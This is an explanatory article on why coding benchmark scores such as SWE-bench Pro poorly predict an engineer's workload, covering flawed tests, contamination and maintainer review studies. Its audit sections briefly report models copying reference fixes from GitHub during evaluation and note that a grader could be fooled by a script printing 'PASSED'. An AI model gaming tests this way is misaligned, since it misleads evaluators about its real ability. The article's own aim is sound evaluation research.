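# Coding benchmarks and one engineer's work: why scores predict it poorly, and what small task sets can show

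## What a coding benchmark score reports and what an engineer wants to know

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks and a fixed way of grading them. Researchers and companies use benchmarks to compare AI systems. The usual result is a pass rate, the share of tasks on which a system's output meets the grading rule. AI companies publish pass rates when they release a model, and engineers look at them when they choose a tool. In June 2026, for example, R&D World (2026) listed Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 at 80.0% on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark whose tasks are changes to existing software projects.

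An engineer cannot infer from this score that the model will complete four in five of the jobs she gives it. In *What are popular AI coding benchmarks actually measuring?*, the software developer Atharva Raykar reports that a Claude model with 80% on SWE-bench did not get 80% of Raykar's own requests right at the first attempt. Raykar thinks this is because the benchmarks measure something narrower than their names suggest. Following a single task from its origin to its grade shows how narrow the measurement is.

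### From a merged fix to a graded task

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), from which SWE-bench Pro and several other benchmarks descend, takes its test questions from public records on GitHub, a site where developers keep and discuss code. An issue on GitHub is a ticket that describes a bug or requests a feature. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which the project's maintainers merge if they accept it. When a merged pull request resolves an issue, the record includes a written description of the problem, the code before the fix, and a fix the maintainers accepted.

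The researchers collected about 93,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept the 11,407 that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's test files. Tests are short programs that run a piece of the code and check the result, so a change to them suggests that the contributor wrote a check for the fix. For each pull request they kept, the researchers took a snapshot of the repository (the project's full set of files) from just before the change. They used the issue's text as the problem statement and left out comments made after work on the fix began, since those might give away the answer. The contributor's edits to test files became hidden tests, and the remaining edits became the reference solution, which the model never sees.

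Next they ran the hidden tests twice, once on the snapshot alone and once with the reference solution in place. They kept a task only if at least one test failed the first time and passed the second, which Jimenez and colleagues call a fail-to-pass test. They also kept the tests that passed both times, called pass-to-pass tests, to check that a solution didn't break features that already worked. The researchers removed tasks whose tests called a function by a name that first appeared in the reference solution, because nobody could guess the name from the issue. This left 2,294 tasks, about one for every 40 pull requests.

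Grading repeats the procedure with the model's patch (a file listing the lines to add and remove) in place of the reference solution. The grading program restores the snapshot, adds the hidden tests, applies the patch and runs the tests. The task counts as solved only if all the fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests pass. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests. There is no partial credit, so a patch that fixes the bug but breaks an existing feature gets the same zero as a patch that does nothing. Nobody reads the code during grading, so a patch can get full credit even if a maintainer would refuse to merge it.

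SWE-bench Pro has the same design, except that people rewrote the problem statements to fill in missing information and added requirements that match the tests. Fable 5's score of 80.0% therefore means that four in five of its patches passed the tests on unusually well-specified changes.

The score is also an average, weighted by how many suitable tasks each project happened to supply. In the original SWE-bench, the web framework Django accounts for 850 of the 2,294 tasks because it had many suitable pull requests. Pass rates can differ widely between projects. When Jimenez and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude 2 the files that needed editing, it solved 4.8% of all tasks, but 15.9% of those from the networking library Requests and 1.9% of those from the algebra system SymPy. The exact figures deserve little trust, because Claude 2 was a weak model by today's standard and Requests supplied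 only 44 tasks. Still, any model's pass rate depends on which projects supplied the tasks, and in what proportion.

### The model and its harness

In those first experiments, the model received some files and wrote one patch. A coding agent today is a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits code in a loop until it stops. The software around the model, called the harness, includes the prompts, the tools, the loop and the rules for trying again. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo solved 1.31% of SWE-bench tasks in the one-patch setup. The SWE-bench website lists a score of 12.47% for the same model in SWE-agent, a harness that members of the same research group later built to let a model search and edit the repository step by step. The research group Epoch AI studied a later version of the benchmark and concluded that the harness determines the score as much as the model's ability does.

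Engineers can use the same model in several harnesses. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for that model, mentions both the company's own Codex harness and that of Devin, another company's coding agent. Settings also affect a model's score. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, notes that at its maximum effort setting Fable 5.2 cost an average of $44.70 per task on one benchmark and scored lower than at the next setting down. An engineer chooses a tool, meaning a model in a particular harness with particular settings, and a published score applies to one such combination.

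### The benchmarks of late 2026

*Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools* (Berndt, Ralph and colleagues, 2026) found nine coding benchmarks in the reports that accompanied three leading models that autumn: OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Kind of task and grading | Models with a score in their maker's report |
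|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 1,865 | Changes to projects from 41 repositories; tests | Opus 5.5 |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 619 | JavaScript problems that include images or video; tests | Opus 5.5 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | GitHub issues in nine programming languages; tests | Opus 5.5 |
| SWE-Atlas | 284 | Questions about code, test writing, refactoring; automatic checks and rubrics | GPT-6 Astra (questions only) |
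| FrontierCode | 150 | Tasks by maintainers of 36 repositories; tests, other checks and an AI judge | GPT-6 Astra, Opus 5.5 |
| DeepSWE | 113 | New tasks for 91 repositories; hand-written tests of behaviour | All three |
| Vibe Code Bench | 100 | Whole web applications from a description; an AI agent tries them in a browser | Gemini 4 Argon |
| Terminal-Bench | 66 | Complex work on the command line; automatic checks | All three |
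| FrontierSWE | 34 | Very long technical projects; automatic checks | Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon |

The table omits SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of 500 tasks that OpenAI published in August 2024 and that became a standard figure in announcements of new models. OpenAI stopped using it in February 2026, citing contamination (the presence of benchmark tasks or their solutions in training data) in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). OpenAI recommends SWE-bench Pro instead, which is the largest benchmark in the table. Outsiders can run only its public set, which has 731 tasks according to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

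Only DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench appear in all three reports, so a reader who wants to compare the three models on the makers' own figures has 113 tasks of one kind and 66 of another. Epoch AI notes that each system attempts the full DeepSWE set four times, which reduces the effect of luck but adds no new tasks.

FrontierSWE is smaller still, with 34 tasks, because each takes so long to run. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)*, an agent gets five attempts at each task and may work for up to 20 hours on each attempt. The tasks include rewriting the version-control program git in the language Zig and training a model to forecast the weather. Few engineers have ever faced a job like any of the 34. Each task is graded from 0 to 100%, so one task is worth almost three points of the total. In November 2026 Franzen gave Fable 5.2 a score of 69.9% and GPT-6 Astra 65.5%, a difference equal to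 about one and a half tasks.

### Three different predictions

An engineer's workload, meaning the mix of tasks she brings to the tool, might be 30% bug fixes, 40% refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does) and 30% questions about existing code. *SWE Atlas*, by Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, includes 70 tasks on refactoring and 124 on questions about a codebase. OpenAI's report covers only the questions from that suite, and the other two reports leave the suite out, so none of the three gives a separate score for refactoring, the largest part of her work.

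She may want to know how often a tool will succeed on her own tasks. Write *b*, *r* and *q* for its success rates on her bug fixes, refactorings and questions. Her overall rate is then

0.3*b* + 0.4*r* + 0.3*q*.

Suppose an 80% benchmark score carries over in full to her bug fixes, which is a generous assumption. Bug fixes would then contribute 24 percentage points to her overall success rate. Refactoring and questions could add anywhere from 0 to 70 points, so the overall rate could be anywhere from 24% to 94%. To narrow that range, she needs results on refactoring and questions, graded as strictly as she would grade them. She also needs evidence that the benchmark score carries over to her bug fixes.

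Often, though, the engineer only has to choose between two tools, so only the difference between them matters. If her bug fixes are harder than the benchmark's and both tools score 20 points lower on them, the benchmark scores will overestimate her success rate by 20 points but still rank the tools correctly. Ranking the tools is in this respect easier than predicting her success rate, and how much easier depends on the gap between their scores.

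OpenAI's cheaper model GPT-6.2 Sol came within 0.5 points of its flagship GPT-6.2 Astra on FrontierCode 2.0, at about a fifth of the cost, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). If Astra's half-point lead carries over to the engineer's bug fixes, it amounts to 0.15 points across her whole workload, and a 0.4-point lead for Sol in refactoring would cancel it. In a set of 150 tasks, the size Berndt and colleagues give for an earlier version of FrontierCode, half a point is less than one task. The difference in scores is too small to justify choosing one model over the other, though the difference in price might.

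Models with similar scores can also have different strengths. When Jimenez and colleagues gave models the files to edit, Claude 2 solved 110 tasks and SWE-Llama 13b, a small model they had trained, solved 91. Claude 2 solved only 42% of the tasks that SWE-Llama solved, so SWE-Llama solved more than 50 tasks that Claude 2 did not. Strong tools have less room to differ in this way, because if two of them each pass 80% of the same benchmark, at least 60% of its tasks must be ones that both solve. But the remaining tasks determine the ranking, and an engineer whose work resembles those tasks may find the published order reversed.

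R&D World's table includes two tools that are far apart on SWE-bench Pro, Fable 5 at 80.0% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 58.6%. If that 21.4-point gap held for her bug fixes, it would give Fable 5 a lead of 6.4 points across her whole workload. GPT-5.5 would have to be 16 points better at refactoring to draw level, assuming the two were equal on questions. That is possible, but it would be a large advantage in one kind of work for the tool that did much worse on the benchmark. How common such reversals are depends on how closely ability at one kind of coding work tracks ability at others. Evidence on that point can support a ranking of distant tools, but it leaves her success rate as uncertain as before. It helps much less with close tools, because small differences between kinds of work, or luck in the choice of tasks, can exceed the gap.

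### Kinds of validity

Each of these predictions is an inference from performance on a test to something outside it. Psychologists developed a vocabulary for such inferences long before coding benchmarks existed, because they too used short sets of questions to judge a trait or forecast how someone would do in a job.

Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the ability it is said to measure. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out the idea in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955) for traits that no single observation can settle, so testers must link them to behaviour through theory and several kinds of evidence. "Software engineering capability" is a construct of this type, and broader claims about it need more evidence. Epoch AI says that a near-perfect score on SWE-bench Verified would be strong evidence that models can fix small to medium issues in Python repositories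 on their own. This narrow claim is much easier to defend than one about software engineering as a whole.

Content validity is the degree to which a test's tasks represent all the parts of what the test is meant to measure. A benchmark made up only of bug fixes has poor content validity as a measure of the example engineer's workload, however well each task is written, because it leaves out 70% of what she does. Predictive validity is the degree to which a score predicts a later outcome of interest, such as whether a team accepts the work. A test can have predictive validity without good coverage if the abilities it samples happen to rise and fall with the ones it omits.

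Samuel Messick's *Validity* (1987), which Berndt and colleagues cite, argues that validity belongs to the interpretation and use of a score, not to the test itself. On that view it makes little sense to call SWE-bench Pro valid or invalid outright. The same score might be good evidence for choosing between two tools whose scores are far apart, but poor evidence for a tool's success rate. Only a comparison with outcomes at work can show whether a score predicts them, and for some years such comparisons were scarce. In *Do LLM coding benchmarks measure real-world utility?* (January 2025), the computer scientist Ehud Reiter called SWE-bench the best coding benchmark he was aware of, but he knew of no data on whether a model that did well on it would also be useful to working developers.

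## Flawed tasks, leaked answers and undefined abilities in coding benchmarks

We can learn little about an engineer's work from a benchmark score if the grades behind it are wrong. Only bad patches should fail, and a model should pass by working out the fix, not by remembering it or looking it up. During 2026, several groups checked SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro and found that their grades often did not meet these standards.

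### Tests that reject correct fixes

By early 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks, OpenAI examined the 138 of 500 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they reported. OpenAI concluded in February that 59.4% of the 138 tasks, about 82, had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve as written.

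In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests accepted only one way of writing the fix. One task is to fix a tool that draws diagrams of Python code but ignores type hints. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the issue, so a working fix that uses any other name fails. The makers of SWE-bench had tried to filter out such tasks, and three experts had checked each task again for the Verified subset, but this one remained. Another 18.8% had tests for behaviour that wasn't mentioned in the issue. In one case, a contributor had fixed three bugs in a single pull request, and the tests covered all three although the task described only one. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

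OpenAI checked the tasks most likely to have bad tests, so the 59.4% is not an error rate for the whole benchmark. Even if the other 362 tasks were sound, the 82 faulty ones would make up 16.4% of the benchmark. A model that solved every sound task and no faulty one would score about 84%, three points above the best score at the time.

Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, gave two language models the description and tests of each of the 500 tasks and asked whether every reasonable fix by a competent developer would pass. Both models answered no for 23% of the tasks. The method seems fairly reliable. On tasks whose quality was already known, it caught 89% of the faulty ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones.

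Aggarwal and Hu then had a model loosen the strict tests, and they regraded 2,186 failed patches from the 30 best entries on the public leaderboard. Of these, 61% passed, enough to raise an entry's score by up to 12 percentage points. These figures are probably somewhat high, since looser tests can also let bad patches through. When they loosened the tests in the same way for tasks that neither model had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed.

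### Answers in the training data

OpenAI first noticed contamination in its own GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. The tests for one task require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue does not ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added a parameter with that name around version 4.1. A model trained on text about the real fix can therefore pass a test that a correct but different fix would fail.

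To look for contamination in other companies' models, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about every task in the benchmark. For each task, GPT-5 had the description, reference solution and tests, and up to 15 turns to draw out details that GPT-5 itself had not supplied. A judge model rated each answer. For the strongest cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much.

All three models produced details they could hardly have guessed:

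- GPT-5.2, given a fragment of one issue, named the right class and method and the exact condition that the fix had added.
- Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and method changed in another fix, and quoted a code comment from it word for word.
- Gemini 3 Flash received only a task's identifier, and reproduced details of the issue and the fix, down to the line numbers.

These examples prove that the models had seen some of the answers. OpenAI didn't say how many, and the examples don't show how many points the exposure added to the models' scores. The news site The Decoder pointed out that OpenAI might have a strategic reason to call the benchmark contaminated, since contamination can make its rivals' models look better. But OpenAI reported the problem in its own model too, and researchers outside OpenAI have also found it.

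One such group, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), tried to measure the effect in their paper *Schrödinger's Code Repository*. They first showed a model each issue piece by piece, gave it no access to the code, and had experts look for details in its answers that were not in the prompt. Every model gave such details on more than 65% of the tasks. This figure includes cases where a model only named the right file or function, which it might do from general knowledge of Django. On more than 18% of tasks, models recalled part of the actual patch or its tests.

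Next they disguised the repositories. They reworded the issues, renamed files, classes and functions throughout (`QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`), reordered definitions and rewrote the code near the bug without changing what it did. The bug and the tests stayed the same, but the scores fell:

| Model | Original repositories | Disguised repositories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% |
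| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% |

Gemini's drop of 14.4 points is the largest partly because the researchers ran it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage. They tested each change separately on three models. Rewording the issue lowered scores by at most 2 points, while renaming lowered them by 6 to 7.4. Familiar names seem to have helped the models navigate the code.

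Odd names might simply make code harder to follow, so Chen and colleagues repeated the test on 110 tasks that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini. It scored 17.27% both times. That supports their explanation, but not very strongly, because 17.27% is 19 tasks and a drop in the same proportion as before would have been only four or five tasks. They also did not test any of today's top-ranked models. Familiarity raised the scores of the models they did test by several points, and an engineer with a private codebase should not expect that help.

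### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro in February. It had found some contamination there too, but less, and no model had reproduced a complete fix. Over eight months, the best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI audited this benchmark as well and published the results in July 2026.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automatic filter that flagged 286 of 731 tasks as suspicious. Coding agents then investigated each flagged task in its repository several times, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the total. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. The true share could be higher, since neither review covered the 445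 tasks the filter had passed.

OpenAI sorted most of the faults into four kinds. Three of them make correct patches fail: overly strict tests, underspecified prompts, and misleading prompts, which point a model towards behaviour that the tests reject. OpenAI had already found the first two in SWE-bench Verified. The fourth kind, low-coverage tests, check too little of the requested change, so an incomplete patch passes. The two reviews disagreed most about low coverage, which the engineers chose as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks and the agent review in 4.1%.

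If about 30% of the tasks are broken, and most of the faults make correct patches fail, a score of 80.3% is higher than expected. A model that solved every sound task and no broken one would score about 70%. Low-coverage tests explain some of the excess, because a model can pass those tasks without a full solution. Counting those tasks as passable raises the ceiling to between 75% and 77%, still below 80.3%.

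Models can also pass a strict test by making the same choice as the original developer, whether by convention, luck or memory. On SWE-bench Verified, the 30 best entries solved an average of 31% of the tasks that Aggarwal and Hu flagged as too strict. A model that solved every sound task in SWE-bench Pro and 31% of the rest would score about 79%.

Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that a frontier model copied the reference solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked GitHub, the model still solved only 237 of them. The other 114 tasks are almost 16% of the benchmark. Evaluators can prevent this kind of cheating. Epoch AI reports in *SWE-bench Verified* that it runs that benchmark without network access and deletes the part of each repository's history that contains the fix.

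Some of the rise from 23.3% to 80.3% probably reflects a low starting score. Scale AI, the company that created SWE-bench Pro, published the 23.3% on its Scale Labs site as the score of OpenAI's GPT-5 in the SWE-agent harness. On another Scale AI leaderboard, *SWE-Bench Pro*, GPT-5 scored 36.3% in the same harness with a high effort setting, no cost limit and up to 250 turns. Better settings may explain up to 13 points of the 57-point rise, and later models the rest.

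Outsiders cannot tell how much each of these causes contributed, because OpenAI did not publish its verdict on each task. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, objects to this and argues that every published score should come with an audit trail: what reviewers found, which unstated details the tests depend on, how leaks were handled, and a second score on the cleaner tasks. AI companies know about the problem. Ganhotra notes that when OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it attached a warning about evidence of memorisation to the model's SWE-bench Pro score.

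### How the errors affect a comparison

The effects of too-strict and too-weak tests might cancel out on average. According to Aggarwal and Hu, researchers on an earlier project, SWE-ABS, wrote stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified, which rejected about 20% of the 30 best entries' passing patches. Those entries score about 75% on average, so this correction would lower their scores by about 15 points, while loosening the strict tests would raise them by at most 12.

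An engineer who read the average score as a success rate on these tasks might therefore be close to right, but only by luck. She could still choose the wrong tool, because the errors affect some tools more than others. All 30 entries changed rank under the stronger tests.

A lead of two or three points on either benchmark is thus poor evidence that one tool is better, even at the benchmark's own tasks. Larger leads are stronger evidence. The errors could explain all of Fable 5's 21-point lead over GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Pro only if they favoured Fable 5 very heavily. That could happen if only Fable 5 had access to the answers, so it is worth checking whether the evaluator blocked network access.

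### Abilities that nobody defined

Even if every grade were correct, a reader would still need to know what ability the score measures. Berndt and colleagues looked for a statement of that ability in the publications that introduced the nine benchmarks in the makers' reports. Only those for DeepSWE and SWE-bench Multilingual stated it explicitly. For six others, the researchers had to infer a label from the task descriptions, and FrontierSWE's launch post gave too little information to infer one.

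For SWE-bench Pro they settled on "software development capability", because its makers write that it captures the complexity and diversity of real software development. The benchmark tests whether a model can change a repository to match a description. Software development also includes reviewing code, designing a system and working out what a client wants, and a model could be bad at all three and still get a high score. Without a definition of the capability, nobody can say whether leaving them out is a flaw or a sensible limit.

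Most of the benchmarks also summarise the ability they test in one number. Seven of the eight that Berndt and colleagues could analyse report a pass rate, and for five of them it is the only main measure. The other two, FrontierCode and SWE-Atlas, add scores from rubrics, which are lists of criteria for judging a solution. Vibe Code Bench instead reports the share of workflows (sequences of steps in a web application) that pass, and a workflow passes if at least 90% of its steps succeed. Engineers often can't break a total score down by language or difficulty, because of the seven benchmarks with public data, only four label each task with its programming language and only two with its difficulty.

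*Measuring what Matters* offers a way to check a benchmark for such gaps. For this review, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts examine 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% defined what they measured, though nearly half of those definitions were contested. Some 53% gave evidence that the benchmark was a valid measure of it, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Few of the 445 were about writing code, so the percentages may not hold for coding benchmarks, but the resulting checklist applies to them well enough. It has eight recommendations:

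1. Define the ability, and state which parts of it the benchmark leaves out.
2. Measure only that ability. A test that depends on an unstated function name also measures luck or memory.
3. Choose tasks that represent the whole range of the ability, for instance by random sampling. SWE-bench took whichever merged changes came with suitable tests.
4. Explain the limits of any reused material. SWE-bench reuses tests that contributors wrote to check one particular fix.
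5. Test for contamination, and keep some tasks back. SWE-bench Pro does keep some back: 30 of its 41 repositories are outside the public set.
6. Report the uncertainty of each score and use statistics to compare models. Scale AI's leaderboard gives a margin of error.
7. Study the failures to see whether they come from a lack of the ability or from something else. OpenAI's audits did this, but only after companies had been quoting the scores for months.
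8. Justify the claim that the tasks and the scoring measure the ability, and that the ability matters in practice.

Bean and colleagues don't expect a benchmark to meet every point on the list. They apply it to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and find probable contamination and no error analysis. They still call GSM8K generally valid for school mathematics, and ask for more clarity only where people treat it as a test of logical reasoning.

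### Repaired and newly written benchmarks

Coding benchmarks can still be useful despite these problems. Berndt and colleagues state that their findings do not show any benchmark to be invalid. They did a preliminary study of what the publications report and did not examine how each team had validated its work. The audits have also led to repairs.

The most thorough revision is SWE-bench Pro V2, released in October 2026 by Scale AI and Reflection AI. Dan and colleagues repaired 391 of the 731 public tasks and discarded 89. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours judging the tasks that an automated audit had flagged. Whenever they corrected an instruction, a second engineer had to solve the new version from its text alone, without having seen the original task or the reference solution.

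| Main fault | Tasks repaired or discarded | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty grading program or environment | 247 | Lowers |
| Requirement missing from the instruction | 141 | Lowers |
| Tests too weak | 34 | Raises |
| Instruction gives away the solution or tests | 22 | Raises |
| Instruction contradicts the tests | 15 | Lowers |
| Other | 21 | Unclear |

Most of these faults lower scores, although many of the grading repairs fix occasional crashes and may have changed few results. The new version also blocks all network connections except to the model, and it grades each patch in a fresh copy of the repository. Under the old procedure, an agent could get full marks by replacing the Python program with a script that printed "PASSED".

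With these changes, Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the remaining 642 tasks, Fable 5.1 solves 99.1%, and the weakest of the 11 systems tested solves 87.2%. So the strongest models' failures on the old version were probably due more to its faults than to limits in their ability. The cleaner benchmark is also much less useful for choosing between these models, since Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 are two tasks apart. Some of the successes may still come from memory, because the fixes were public before the companies trained these models.

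Other teams write new tasks instead of reusing old pull requests. For FrontierCode, project maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task. They tested their grading by trying to get a deliberately bad solution accepted and a good but unusual one rejected. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, report a false-positive rate 81% lower than SWE-bench Pro's. They work for Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, and outsiders can't check the figure because the tasks are kept private to protect them. For *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), experts wrote 100 tasks and compared them with 93 public datasets to rule out near-copies. They published 24 of the tasks, a compromise between protecting the set and letting outsiders check it.

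New tasks can have weak tests too. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, call DeepSWE's hand-written tests the strongest they examined. They removed one block of changes at a time from DeepSWE's reference solutions and graded what was left. On 36 of 106 tasks, at least one of these incomplete solutions still got full marks. They also damaged the output of correct solutions on Terminal-Bench. On 6 of the 33 tasks they could run, the tests accepted a result that broke a stated requirement.

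More work could fix these faults too, but the 642 tasks in SWE-bench Pro V2 would still be changes to 11 open-source projects in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript. Even a model that solved all of them would not have been tested on the work of an engineer who spends her week answering questions about an old C++ system.

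## The difference between passing tests and being accepted by maintainers

Even when the tests are sound, a patch can pass all of them and an engineer may still refuse to merge it. Maintainers care about how code is written as well as what it does, because other people will have to read and change it later.

Lu and colleagues describe a FrontierCode task that asks for a function called `LOG_WARNING`, which should print all of a program's warnings to the standard error stream. When a warning was several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the new function for the first line and wrote the other lines directly to the error stream. The output is correct, so the patch would pass a test that checks only the output. It still fails the task's criteria, because if somebody later changes where `LOG_WARNING` sends its text, the first line of these warnings will go to the new place and the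 rest will still go to the standard error stream.

"Success" can therefore mean that the hidden tests pass or that a responsible person would merge the change. Most published scores use the first meaning, but an engineer usually cares about the second.

### METR's study with maintainers

METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares test results with maintainers' judgments on 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, recruited four active maintainers of projects in the benchmark, two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches, 265 of which had passed the tests. The patches came from Epoch AI's earlier runs of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

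METR uploaded each patch to a private copy of the repository, and the maintainers reviewed it on GitHub as they would any other pull request. They either accepted it or requested changes and gave a main reason. METR did not tell them whether a person or an AI had written the patch. It also made allowances that helped the AI patches, removing leftover debugging files and asking the maintainers not to object if a patch lacked its own tests.

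Reviewers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also had the maintainers review 47 of the benchmark's reference solutions, which people had written and the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. Most of the rejected patches were probably close to acceptable, since the maintainers judged the human patches to be 90% of the way to a mergeable change on average.

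METR divided the models' acceptance rates by the 68% to account for good patches that the maintainers reject. If the maintainers accept a model's patches on 34% of the tasks, its adjusted rate is 50%, because 34 / 0.68 = 50. The adjustment assumes that the maintainers are as hard on good AI patches as on good human ones, and that they never accept a bad patch by mistake.

On average, the models' test pass rate was 24.2 percentage points higher than their adjusted acceptance rate. The standard error, a measure of how much an estimate might vary by chance, was 2.7 points, so luck in the choice of patches is very unlikely to explain the gap. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. Together, these gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of tasks, while maintainers accepted their patches on about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. METR concludes that maintainers would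 reject roughly half of the patches that pass.

The gap is less certain than its standard error suggests, because METR treats the 68% as exact even though it comes from only 47 patches. The true figure could plausibly be from about 55% to 81%, which would make the gap 16 points at the low end and 30 at the high end. METR also counted every patch that failed the tests as refused. In a small check, it found a wrongly rejected patch on only one of 27 tasks, but later audits of SWE-bench Verified found many more tests that reject correct fixes. Both problems could shrink the gap, but neither is likely to remove it.

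### Why maintainers refused the patches

Some of the rejected patches left the reported problem unsolved or broke other code, and the tests were too weak to detect this. Others worked but were verbose or did not follow the project's conventions.

The mix of reasons for failure varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more passing patches that did not properly solve the problem. Opus 4 had only slightly more patches accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its failures passed the tests and fell short only on code quality. Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality, and GPT-5 was much weaker in that area than Anthropic's models.

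The gap also depended on the project. METR's adjusted figures were 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. An engineer therefore can't turn a benchmark score into an acceptance rate by subtracting 24 points. Her project's maintainers might be stricter than pytest's. Or she might be writing a script that nobody else will read, in which case passing the tests is nearly enough.

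### The earlier study of larger tasks

The maintainers' study mostly covers small fixes, with reference solutions that change about 17 lines on average. METR's earlier *Research Update*, from August 2025, made a similar comparison on 18 larger tasks from two mature open-source projects. The reference solutions averaged over 500 lines, and people took an average of 1.3 hours per task. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 points.

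METR's own staff then reviewed 15 of the patches and found none that a project could merge as it stood. Only four of the 15 had passed the tests:

| Problem | Patches that failed the tests (11) | Patches that passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests | 91% | 100% |
| Poor or missing documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
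| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

Four patches are too few to estimate an acceptance rate. Even if half of all passing patches were mergeable, reviewers would reject all four about one time in 16. The reviewers also counted missing tests against a patch, but the later study did not.

The estimates of repair time may be more useful to an engineer. METR thought a person would need about 26 minutes to make each of the four passing patches mergeable, a third of the average time to do such a task from scratch. The estimates are very rough, but they suggest that a patch that fails review can still save work.

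### Limits and later models

In both studies the agent had one attempt and no feedback from a reviewer. People usually revise a pull request after a review, and an engineer can ask an agent to do the same. METR therefore does not claim that the models were incapable of writing mergeable patches, and thinks that better prompts might fix many of the quality problems.

The maintainers also reviewed patches for old issues without the automatic checks that normally run on a pull request, although METR told them that the patches had passed tests. The maintainers may have recognised some of the human patches as ones their project had already merged. If that made them more lenient toward those patches, the 68% is too high and the adjusted gap too large.

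METR also checked whether the gap was growing. The acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the pass rate, with a standard error of 5.5. This is weak evidence that the gap was growing, since researchers usually want an effect about twice its standard error. When METR kept only the models that had been the best available at their release, the difference in growth fell to 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1, which is indistinguishable from zero. The gap shrank over time in scikit-learn.

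A forum post, *Are LLMs not getting better?*, nevertheless concluded from these data that models had not improved at programming for over a year. Five models are too few to support that conclusion. The post also pointed out that nobody had measured acceptance as carefully for any model after Sonnet 4.5. That still seems true in December 2026, and the gap is serious because today's models are much stronger. The evidence on newer models comes from benchmarks designed to imitate a reviewer.

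### Benchmarks that grade code quality

These benchmarks keep the tests and add quality criteria. People write or approve the criteria beforehand, and programs and AI models apply them to each patch. This takes much less human effort than asking a maintainer to read every patch, but it works only if the AI models' judgments match those of human reviewers.

FrontierCode has the strictest definition of a mergeable patch. The maintainers who wrote its tasks divided their criteria into blockers, which would stop them from merging a change, and less serious points such as readability. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero, and any other patch gets a weighted score for the criteria it meets. Some checks need no AI judge. For instance, the grading program can run the agent's tests on the unfixed code, where they should fail if they test the fix.

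LLM Reference's *FrontierCode 1.1 Main* lists a best score of 54.6% in October 2026, for Claude Opus 5.5 on the 100 hardest tasks. A patch that clears every blocker can still lose points on the other criteria, so this score is not an acceptance rate. It implies that at least 54.6% of the model's attempts cleared every blocker.

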